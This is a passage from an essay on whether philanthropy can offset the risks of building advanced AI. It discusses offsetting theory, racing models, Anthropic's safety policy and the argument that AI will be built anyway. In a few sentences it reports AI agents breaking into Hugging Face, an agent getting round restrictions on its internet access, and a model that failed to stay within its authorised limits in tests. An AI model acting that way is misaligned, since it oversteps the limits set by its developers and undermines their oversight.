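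He returned to the problem in *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), where he quoted the philosopher Amanda Askell, who had written the brick example with two others and later joined Anthropic. Askell argued that a society in which people did wrong and then paid for it would be a terrible place to live, and that someone who gets into the habit of offsetting will probably do less good than someone who tries to behave well. She concluded that at best we may offset trivial wrongs. She saw it as a weakness that her reasons depend on how the world happens to be, and would not rule out the murder in a world where offsetting corrupted nobody.

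In a later paper, she, John and Wilkinson try to avoid relying on such facts. They start from the assumption that a gift to strangers can make at least one wrong act permissible. Wrong acts can be ordered from the pettiest to the most monstrous, so that each is only slightly worse than the one before. If a gift can offset one act in this order, it would be arbitrary to say that no gift, however large, could offset the next. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a large enough gift could offset murder, and even genocide. They prefer to reject the initial assumption and say that no gift to strangers ever makes a wrong act permissible.

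The argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain still leaves a heap, and so, apparently, does removing them all. Few people conclude that there are no heaps. A defender of offsetting could also say that the price rises without limit as acts approach a certain level of seriousness. Offsetting a broken arm might cost thousands, something much worse might cost more than anyone owns, and beyond some point no sum would be enough. The cut-off would then be less arbitrary, because the price would already be impossible to pay just before it. But this reply does little to help builders, since a risk to everyone alive must be among the most expensive to offset.

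Foerster (2019), in *Moral Offsetting*, shows that offsetting is often hard to justify even for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. His example is Jeff, who calculates that $200 a year to animal charities would prevent as much suffering as his eating meat causes, so he eats meat and gives the $200. A strict consequentialist can reply that Jeff could give the $200 and not eat meat. The offset works only if the consequentialist takes Jeff's weaknesses as fixed and considers what he would actually do. If he would keep the money as a vegetarian, then eating meat and donating leaves the world no worse than giving up meat would.

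The reply to Jeff works less well against the founders of an AI company. Jeff can donate without eating meat, but Anthropic's founders could not have given away $112 billion of Anthropic shares without building Anthropic. Foerster's definition of moral offsetting excludes cases where the good act is impossible without the bad one. He compares them to treading on a man's foot because the man is blocking the only way to five people who need rescue. John and colleagues likewise say that someone who can give only with money from the harmful act is probably choosing the lesser evil rather than offsetting.

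The founders can fairly say that they couldn't have given the money without doing the harm. Dustin Moskovitz could have, at least in part, because he was already rich from Facebook when he invested in Anthropic. But the founders can't say this about every risk they take, since a slower or more careful company might still have made them very rich. The comparison with the rescuer also helps them only if the harm is minor, like a sore foot. When a rescue would kill somebody, most people think the rescuer must find another way, as Philippa Foot's case of the poisonous gas suggests.

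### Four conditions

In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when it is acceptable to raise a risk with one action and lower it with another. Their examples concern a river, and Berkey restates several of them in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*. In one, a man takes out a motor boat that releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected death from cancer in the town downstream. While he is out, he runs a machine that extracts 100 units. The people downstream are as safe as if he had stayed at home, and he seems to have done nothing wrong.

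First, the gift must protect the same people the technology endangers. In the reply that contains the lottery, Barry and Cullity imagine a boater called Greg who runs his extractor in a different river. The total amount of toxin is the same, but the first town is in more danger. It is hard to see why its residents should accept this because strangers elsewhere are safer.

The gift must also go beyond what the giver already owed. Suppose the townspeople have paid the boater to extract 100 units, and he does so but then releases another 100. He can't count the extraction as an offset because he had to do it anyway. Baras's worry about the wind farm is related, since a gift that pays for something others would have funded also adds nothing. A reader of Alexander's post pointed out that if donors get credit for any improvement on how badly they might have behaved, they have a reason to threaten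 to behave worse.

It is less clear whether the gift must prevent the same kind of harm. Foerster lists this as something a defender of offsetting might require, without endorsing it. John and colleagues doubt that similarity matters in itself, though they think that someone who fights the kind of harm they cause at least shows other people that it is bad. The better reason for the condition is practical, since an extractor can return everyone's risk to its previous level and a free library can't, even if the town values it.

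Finally, the gift has to work in time to prevent the harm. An extractor that starts a year after the boat trip does not help anyone who has already drunk the water.

Unrelated gifts do badly by these standards, though defenders can still call them excellent gifts. Malaria nets may well be additional, and they can work quickly, but they mostly protect young children in Africa from a disease that AI didn't cause. The builder's risk falls on everybody, and the nets leave most of those people no better off.

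Mitigation gifts do much better, because a grant that makes an engineered pandemic less likely protects the same people from the same danger. But they can fail the requirement to go beyond duty. Like the factory owner's filter, a company's tests of its own models are a duty, so they can't offset its risks. And if Dario Amodei is right that the wealthy are obliged to help with the concentration of wealth, the part of his giving that does so can't offset anything else. Leakage can also occur if a charity pays for tests that a company would otherwise have run itself, because the company can then spend the savings on training a more powerful model.

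Barry and Cullity give another case that is harder for builders. Ned is about to take out his boat, which would release 100 units. The boater pays him to stay at home, then goes out and releases 100 units himself. The river is no dirtier than it would have been, yet Barry and Cullity think the boater has done wrong. They give credit only for removing the toxin, not for stopping somebody else's pollution. On this view, a builder couldn't offset its own risks by making a competitor's models safer. Better vaccines and outbreak detection would be more promising because, like the extractor, they reduce the danger whoever causes it.

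Berkey thinks this is too strict. Suppose the boater could either run an extractor for $100 or pay Ned $100 to stay at home. Since the boater could have gone boating permissibly by running the extractor, Berkey doubts that paying Ned instead makes the trip wrong. But Berkey agrees that if no extractor existed, nobody would be entitled to go boating, and paying Ned wouldn't change that. The distinction matters for AI because no one yet has a dependable method for removing the risk that an advanced system escapes human control, so for that risk its builder is like a boater with no extractor. For some kinds of misuse, such as engineered pathogens, partial safeguards exist.

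### An illustrative sum

Some defenders of the people building the technology will find these arguments too fussy and ask whether the gifts are large enough to offset the harm or risk. The following calculation is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true value of its most important number.

Suppose that by building the technology, a company adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance that all 8 billion people die. That is 40 million expected deaths (0.005 × 8 billion). If a charity can save a life for $5,000, saving 40 million lives costs $200 billion. The founders' pledge of $112 billion would save 22.4 million lives at that price, which equals the expected deaths from an added risk of 0.28 percentage points.

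The $5,000 figure is a round number within the range GiveWell has published in recent years for its best charities. But it is the cost of saving a life with the next donation, and it would not hold for all $112 billion. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so 22.4 million lives is about 37 years of malaria deaths worldwide. The money would have to go to more expensive causes long before it ran out. If the average cost were $15,000 a life, the pledge would save about 7.5 million people and match only 0.09 percentage points of risk.

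If we treated Amodei's 25% as the chance that everyone dies, a gift that offsets 0.28 percentage points of that risk would make up for about one-ninetieth of it. The calculation can favour the founders only if Anthropic adds very little to the risk or reduces it.

The same arithmetic gives a target for mitigation gifts. Lowering the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 expected lives. Saving that many people with nets, at $5,000 each, would cost $4 billion. Safety work therefore saves more expected lives than nets if $4 billion of it lowers the risk by more than a hundredth of a point. To cancel the half-point of risk with $112 billion, the founders would need to lower the risk by a hundredth of a point for about every $2.2 billion they spent. This could be easy or impossible, because nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research changes the chance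 of extinction.

The sum counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, and if they are given weight, no number of malaria nets comes close to offsetting the added risk. A gift that reduces the risk of extinction does much better, because lowering the chance by half a percentage point cancels an increase of the same size, however many people would have lived. Broome's distinction between duties of justice and duties to make the world better complicates this. People who never exist can't complain of an injustice, so losing them would breach the second kind of duty, which he also regards as a serious moral fault.

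The sum also leaves out who benefits and who bears the risk. Bed nets might raise the chance that a child in a malarial district survives to adulthood by more than AI lowers it, in which case she has little to complain about. A schoolteacher in Osaka bears the same added half-point of risk and gets nothing in return. A gift unrelated to the risk also does lasting good only if the disaster doesn't happen, because the disaster would kill the children the nets saved along with everyone else.

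How much this unfairness matters depends partly on when one judges it. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) considers what we owe to people who suffer badly from risky activities that benefit society. He works within contractualism, roughly the view that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject any rule allowing it. He finds that the answer depends on how the theory treats risk. One approach looks at each person's chances beforehand, which would satisfy the child in the malarial district but not the teacher. A more demanding approach looks at what happens to the people who actually lose.

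Anyone persuaded by Alexander's murder case will say the calculation is irrelevant, because saving 22 million people doesn't justify endangering one unwilling person. That principle is too strict as stated, since it would also forbid driving. But a builder who relies on the calculation has to explain why it justifies a small chance of killing everyone but not the certain killing of one man, and the difference between risk and certainty is only part of the explanation.

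### Whether the money comes in time

Delay makes carbon offsets only slightly less effective. Barry and Cullity suppose that, over a 75-year lifetime, a person's offsets take effect a year after the emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a thousand years, so about a thousandth of the harm remains. That reduces Broome's estimate of the harm from six months of lost life to about four hours. Even so, buyers pay a lot more for faster offsets. Baras found the airline Lufthansa charging €770 a tonne for an immediate reduction and €20 for one that would take ten years.

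Dangers from AI may be concentrated in a much shorter period. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the added half-point of risk is spread evenly over the next ten years, and that the founders' gifts take four years to have any effect. Two-fifths of the risk, or 0.2 percentage points, falls within those four years. Later gifts cannot prevent the 16 million expected deaths this represents, and a disaster in that period would also prevent the later gifts from being made.

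The delay is worse when a donor's wealth is in shares. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, has described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on making it safe. He argues that this gives him the most money when AI is advancing fastest, which is when safety work needs it most. He also admits that he can't easily sell his shares, and that the policy works poorly if the danger comes very soon. These limits weaken his argument, because if the shares rise sharply, there will probably be little time left to sell them.

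Anthropic's stock market listing has eased this problem but not removed it. Most of the staff's shares are still locked up, and the founders have set no public timetable. If seven people tried to sell $112 billion of shares quickly, they would push the price down. If they were selling because of an accident that had also frightened other investors, the price would already be falling.

Broome notes that someone who wants to compensate the victims of climate change can let the money grow first. He cites an estimate that, at 5.5% interest, $7.40 put aside today would be enough to compensate for a tonne of carbon dioxide, because most of the harm lies far in the future. Builders who fear a catastrophe within a few years have reason to give sooner. Their shares may grow faster than 5.5%, but a dollar spent on safety before a dangerous system exists could do as much good as many dollars spent afterwards.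 They could borrow against their shares, or promise grants now so that charities can start hiring. By this standard, the OpenAI Foundation's promised minimum, less than 1% of its stake in a year, looks slow, although there may not yet be enough good projects to use much more.

### Alfred Nobel

Alfred Nobel is the usual example of a man who made up for a dangerous invention with a gift. He patented dynamite in 1867, built an international explosives business and later developed ballistite, a smokeless powder for guns. In his 1895 will, he left most of his fortune, about 31 million Swedish kronor, to fund the Nobel Prizes.

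The evidence is poor for the popular story that Alfred Nobel endowed his prizes out of shame. In the story, a French newspaper confused him with his brother Ludvig, who died at Cannes in 1888, and announced that "the merchant of death is dead", which made Nobel resolve to leave a better name behind. *Le Figaro* does seem to have confused the brothers, in a short notice that doubted whether the inventor of dynamite could pass for a benefactor of humanity. But historians have not found the "merchant of death" headline in any newspaper of the time, and no known letter of Nobel's mentions reading his own obituary.

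The story matters because, for Foerster, a good act morally offsets a bad one only if the person does it for that purpose. Without the obituary, there is little sign that Nobel thought he had anything to offset. Miners and railway builders used most of the dynamite, which was far safer to handle than the liquid nitroglycerine that had killed his younger brother Emil in 1864. As for weapons, he told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, once armies could destroy each other in a second.

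If Nobel did mean the prizes as an offset, they fail most of the conditions. The winners in physics and literature were not the people his explosives had killed or endangered. Only the peace prize addresses the same kind of harm, and it was first awarded in 1901, 34 years after the patent and 13 years before a war in which high explosives killed millions. The prizes were at least additional, since nobody could have demanded them of him. They also changed his reputation, and most people now associate his name with science and peace. Foerster argues that a sufficiently good deed can outweigh the blame for a bad one, even if the bad one remains wrong, provided that the giver cares at least partly about the people it helps. If Nobel was to blame for anything, his prizes might qualify.

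## The claim that the technology will be built anyway

Calculations about offsetting depend on how much risk a builder adds, and many builders think they add little or none, because somebody else would build advanced AI if they stopped. Whether or not that would excuse them, the claim combines three predictions about other people: that they will build the technology at all, that they will do so at about the same time, and that they will do so about as dangerously.

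The easiest version of the claim to believe is that someone will eventually build the technology. Inventors often reach the same idea independently, as when Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell both filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on 14 February 1876. Several companies, in more than one country, already have the chips, data and staff to train advanced AI models. But timing matters too. If one company's withdrawal delayed a dangerous system from 2030 to 2040, researchers would have ten more years to learn how to control it, even though someone still built it. Rivals can also meet the same demand with a more dangerous product. Without Alfred Nobel's dynamite, miners would have kept using liquid nitroglycerine, at least for a while, and more of them would probably have died.

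If all three predictions are true, a builder does no harm that others wouldn't have done, but its care does no good either, because the world would have been just as safe with someone else leading. A company therefore can't rely on all three and also claim, as premise 2 does, that things go better if it is among the leaders. It has to say that others would build the technology about as soon but more dangerously. This position is consistent, and is roughly Anthropic's. However, if it matters who leads, a company could also make the world more dangerous by joining, so it needs evidence about whether it is making the world safer or more dangerous.

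### Anthropic's case for taking part

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, but he also thinks rushing would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way, which he calls a "race to the top", is to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others start competing on safety.

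In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how people build it. Anthropic's founders thought they could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without their company, because other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published and would have to match its practices to attract the best staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

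Anthropic has also revised its safety policy to take account of what its competitors do. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification is a collective action problem, in which each party loses by acting alone but all would gain by acting together.

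The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

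Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also hold back if all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments and its own precautions fall short of theirs. A single careless rival close behind would release Anthropic from both commitments, so its firm promises do not apply when a race is likely to be most dangerous. This follows from Anthropic's view that pausing alone could make things worse. The company adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision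 to the company.

Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to pull others upwards, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether the strategy works depends on how much the leader speeds up the field and how much danger that adds.

### When more competitors raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

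Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other important number, μ, reflects how much the teams differ in skill. When μ is small, cutting corners can easily decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/n with n evenly matched teams. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), and if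 this is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions.

Adding teams doesn't change what each team gains by cutting corners, but it reduces what each team risks, because each is less likely to have a win that a disaster could spoil. If μ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With three teams it is 67%, and with five it is 80%. If enmity is only one half, two teams take full precautions and there is no risk, but a third team raises the chance of disaster to 33%.

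A new team can increase the risk even if it doesn't win. If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A strong new team just behind the leader therefore makes the leader less careful.

Adding a team can instead lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete. With μ at 4 and e at one half, going from two teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 3.1%. This requires skill to matter much more than cutting corners. It also requires teams not to know each other's capabilities, but AI companies publish their test scores.

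The model's biggest limitation is that every team has the same motives. No team is more careful by conviction, and none can copy another's safety methods, so the model leaves out the two things Anthropic says it contributes. We can use it to show how an extra competitor can add danger, but not to determine whether Anthropic did.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers how fast the technology is built. In his model, a laboratory that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market but shares the extra risk of catastrophe with everyone else. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting the computing power each may spend on making models more capable, the transition takes 69 months and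 the chance falls to about 4%.

Gan takes the figures of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are assumptions, not estimates of the real danger. The direction of his results is more useful. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the total risk at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each extra laboratory brings its own risk, the others may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

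Gan also considers what happens if one laboratory slows down on its own. Its rivals slow down partway, and the risk falls by much less than under a common rule. This partly supports Anthropic, because restraint by one company achieves little, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that pausing alone would leave the world less safe. Gan warns that rivals' responses depend on how the market rewards the winner. He also holds every laboratory's safety effort fixed, so his model doesn't include an especially careless company that could take the lead.

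*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that built up a risk to themselves. The experimenters varied the size of the risk to see whether people responded to it, to their own taste for risk, or to their position in the race. They found that falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, a careful company that pulls ahead may make those behind it less careful. But the players endangered only themselves, and a company's board might behave better or worse when it is endangering everyone.

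### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of disaster is 10% if an existing rival builds the technology first and 8% if a careful newcomer does. If the newcomer has a one-in-three chance of being first, its entry lowers the overall risk from 10% to 9.33% (two-thirds of 10% plus one-third of 8%), a drop of 0.67 percentage points. But if the added competition raises the risk by more than that, the newcomer's entry makes disaster more likely.

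The margin is narrow because the rivals still win two times out of three, so a one-point change in their risk matters as much as the newcomer's two-point advantage in safety. If the newcomer's arrival makes them hurry, and their risk rises from 10% to 11%, the overall risk returns to 10%. If they copy its safety methods instead, and their risk falls to 9%, the overall risk is 8.67% and the benefit of entering doubles.

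Trying harder to win may not help. Suppose the newcomer skips some tests, which raises its chance of being first to 50% but also raises its own risk to 9%. The gain from entering falls to half a percentage point, even if the rivals don't react.

Charitable gifts could offset only part of the harm from a large mistake. If the race effect is one percentage point, the newcomer has added a third of a point of risk on balance. If the disaster would kill everyone, the expected deaths from that added risk exceed the lives that the Anthropic founders' whole pledge could save. Even on the generous assumption that every $5,000 saves a life, the pledge could offset only 0.28 points of risk.

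In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers the safety practices at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. In the example, he would put the newcomer's risk much closer to the rivals' 10%, which leaves hardly any gain to offset the race effect. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can to some extent, but thinks the effect is weaker than from the lead. If it is only slightly weaker, a careful company could stay a little behind the leaders and get most of the benefit while adding less to the acceleration.

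The example also leaves out the value of delay. Amodei now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he says that a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for one, "made little sense". Models at the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, and he compares studying them for clues about later systems to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

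If he is right, speeding AI up in its early years did little harm, because researchers couldn't have used the extra time well. But legislators need time too. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei writes that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". Legislators could have started on those laws in 2023 without a powerful model to experiment on, though many would probably have waited for clearer signs of danger.

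### How quickly rivals catch up

AI companies often overtake each other. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index of capability. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

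If any one company had vanished in 2026, customers would probably have had a similar model from another within months. But the count covers models, not companies, so it rises even when a company's new model overtakes its own earlier one. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress and that the others will struggle to catch up. If so, the other would have much less reason to hurry if either withdrew.

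Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the real gap is wider, because private tests, which developers can't prepare for, show open models almost twice as far behind as public tests do. If the same ratio applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months. Even that is short compared with the years it takes to bring a new drug or nuclear power station into use.

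These lags measure how long developers take to match an existing model, which is easier than building the first one. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and roughly how much it costs. It can read what the leader publishes, hire the leader's staff, and sometimes train its own model on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. Without these advantages, it might have taken much longer. The four-month lag is therefore good evidence that others will build AI, but weaker evidence that they would have built it at about the same time without the leaders. The lags also don't measure safety. A rival can match a model's test scores while being much more careless, or more careful, about how people use its own model.

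### People and companies that made a difference

Anthropic's founders did much to start the competition they now describe as hard to stop. Several of them worked at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and others found that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase. This gave companies a reason to spend heavily on bigger models. Brown was the first author of the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's first language model to attract wide commercial interest.

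Someone else would probably have found the same things eventually. Researchers at Baidu had published similar patterns in 2017, and Google had invented the design GPT-3 relies on. Nobody knows whether the founders brought the technology forward by three months or three years. They point out that OpenAI would carry on without them, but they helped put it in the lead, using methods that some of them developed.

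In 2022, Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude but held it back, partly because it didn't want to set off a race. OpenAI started one that November by releasing ChatGPT. People who defend building the technology can fairly point out that Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most. But OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT changed the pace of the whole industry. If OpenAI had also waited, the race might have started later, though Google and others had similar models in their laboratories.

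In 2026, AI companies showed that they could stop some of their work without waiting for anyone else. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

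These decisions count against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. They are strongest as evidence that a company's choices affect the danger, because a less cautious company might have released the same model. They are weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for long, since the pauses in August lasted only weeks and OpenAI acted after embarrassing incidents had already given it a commercial reason to be careful.

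Employees can also affect what companies do. In 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei links to it in his September essay where he proposes "pacing the frontier" himself. It's hard to know whether the letter changed his mind, since he gives other reasons, chiefly AI's growing role in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Signing a letter is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. But his story about recruits implies that companies adjust to what skilled people want. If so, a researcher who refuses to do dangerous work has some influence even if the company fills the post.

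The spread of safety policies is probably Anthropic's best evidence of its own influence. In a talk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said other companies followed within a few months of Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked companies to publish theirs before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so some would have appeared anyway.

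If other companies copy Anthropic's policies when it tightens them, they may also copy it when it loosens them, and they can justify doing so with Anthropic's own argument about competitors. Amodei told his audience that Anthropic's commitments had, "fingers crossed", held up pretty well so far, but the company later gave up its promise to pause. On Anthropic's account, it had to weigh the risk that others would follow against the danger of falling behind.

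### Whether the claim makes itself true

Suppose three companies would each rather nobody built a dangerous system, but each expects the other two to build it. All three then go ahead, and each can point to the others as proof that it was right. Critics of the industry suspect that something like this has happened in AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote, "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He blames a status quo in which a few companies compete for customers and investors with little to restrain them. He also observes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. The leader sets much of the pace itself, so it can less plausibly blame its rivals than a company in last place could.

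The best-known case against treating AI as unstoppable is the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) by Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or given up, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. In the 1970s, biologists halted some of their own early recombinant DNA experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. Countries have mostly avoided genetically altering babies, even though no treaty stopped them and some might have hoped for an advantage over the others.

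Her examples show that people can choose not to build something valuable. They are weaker evidence that people can do so for long when a technology already earns tens of billions of dollars a year and armed forces want it. Human cloning would have made few companies rich. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because it was a large industry when many countries turned against it, but those countries could burn coal or gas instead. A country that gave up advanced AI while its rivals kept it would have no such substitute.

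Grace also doubts that AI is an arms race in the usual sense, because the winner of an arms race at least survives. In a 2023 Time article, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. One of them worries that Bob will run, thinks he can run more carefully than Bob, and starts running. This makes the ice more likely to break and gives Bob a reason to run too.

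People can be wrong about whether someone else will build a dangerous technology if they don't. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had never been close to building one either.

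Belief in a race can make the technology more dangerous as well as more likely to be built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. An official who expects the rival to be careless may then cut corners too, making the other side's fear of a careless rival come true.

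A builder can reasonably reply that a belief can be true even if people made it true by believing it. During a bank run, a depositor may know that the bank is sound and that only panic is emptying it, but she will still lose her savings if she is the last to withdraw them. Similarly, an AI company doesn't stop its rivals by ceasing to believe in the race. This reply is strongest for small companies and single employees. It is weaker for a leading AI company, which might influence its rivals, just as a very large depositor might calm the others by announcing that she is leaving her money in the bank.

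The bank run also suggests a remedy. Governments ended most runs by insuring deposits, which removed everyone's reason to rush. The equivalent in AI would be a rule that binds every developer. Several companies might accept one, since Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal in Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto. Their support weakens the claim that each of them would carry on whatever the others did, though they gave up nothing by expressing it. But Alberto reports that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

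At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on how fast they may develop AI, and Gan finds that in his model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

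How close China is therefore matters a lot, and the evidence is mixed. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead. But several of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the lag of four to eight months leaves little room for a long pause. The argument for building AI quickly because China would otherwise get there first works only if the gap is small, while the argument that the West can slow down without losing its lead works only if the gap is large or can be widened.

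Amodei wants to widen America's lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by preventing the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models. If these measures set China back by several years, American companies would have less reason to hurry. If they set it back by only a few months, a long American pause would require China's agreement, unless Americans were willing to let China lead.

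## Whether it is an excuse that someone else would have done it

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has taken a job to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons and says he can't accept. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he says the laboratory's work will continue regardless. If George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such objections, who would probably push the research along faster.

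Bernard Williams invented George for his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. The first two premises of the builder's argument are true in the story, because the work will happen anyway and will do less damage if George does it. If George is still right to refuse, someone can accept all the builder's predictions and deny that they justify building.

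### George's integrity

Williams thought a utilitarian would tell George to take the job, and would find the answer obvious. He traced this to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that if only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. On this view, if George refuses and the keener man develops a worse weapon, George is as responsible for it as if he had made it.

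Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connected this with integrity, by which he meant acting from the few convictions a person takes seriously "as what his life is about". If George must drop his convictions whenever somebody else's plans change the calculation, then what he does with his life depends on how keen the other man is.

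The consequentialist answer is that George cares more about avoiding involvement than about the people the weapons might kill. Williams took this charge seriously, and his other example shows why. Jim, a traveller, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot, though he denied that this was obvious. But he didn't think that calling a refusal squeamish could settle either case. George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and dismissing it as an unpleasant feeling doesn't show that the belief is false.

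An AI company's employee is in much the same position as George if she thinks nobody should build the technology. Many employees don't think that and joined because they wanted AI to be safe, so integrity gives them no reason to refuse. Founders are less like George, who didn't set up the laboratory. Williams admitted that examples like his leave out how the person got into the situation. That history matters for Anthropic's founders, whose earlier research helped to start the race. Unlike George, investors seldom need the money, and they can usually refuse and lose only the profit.

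### Harms that many people cause together

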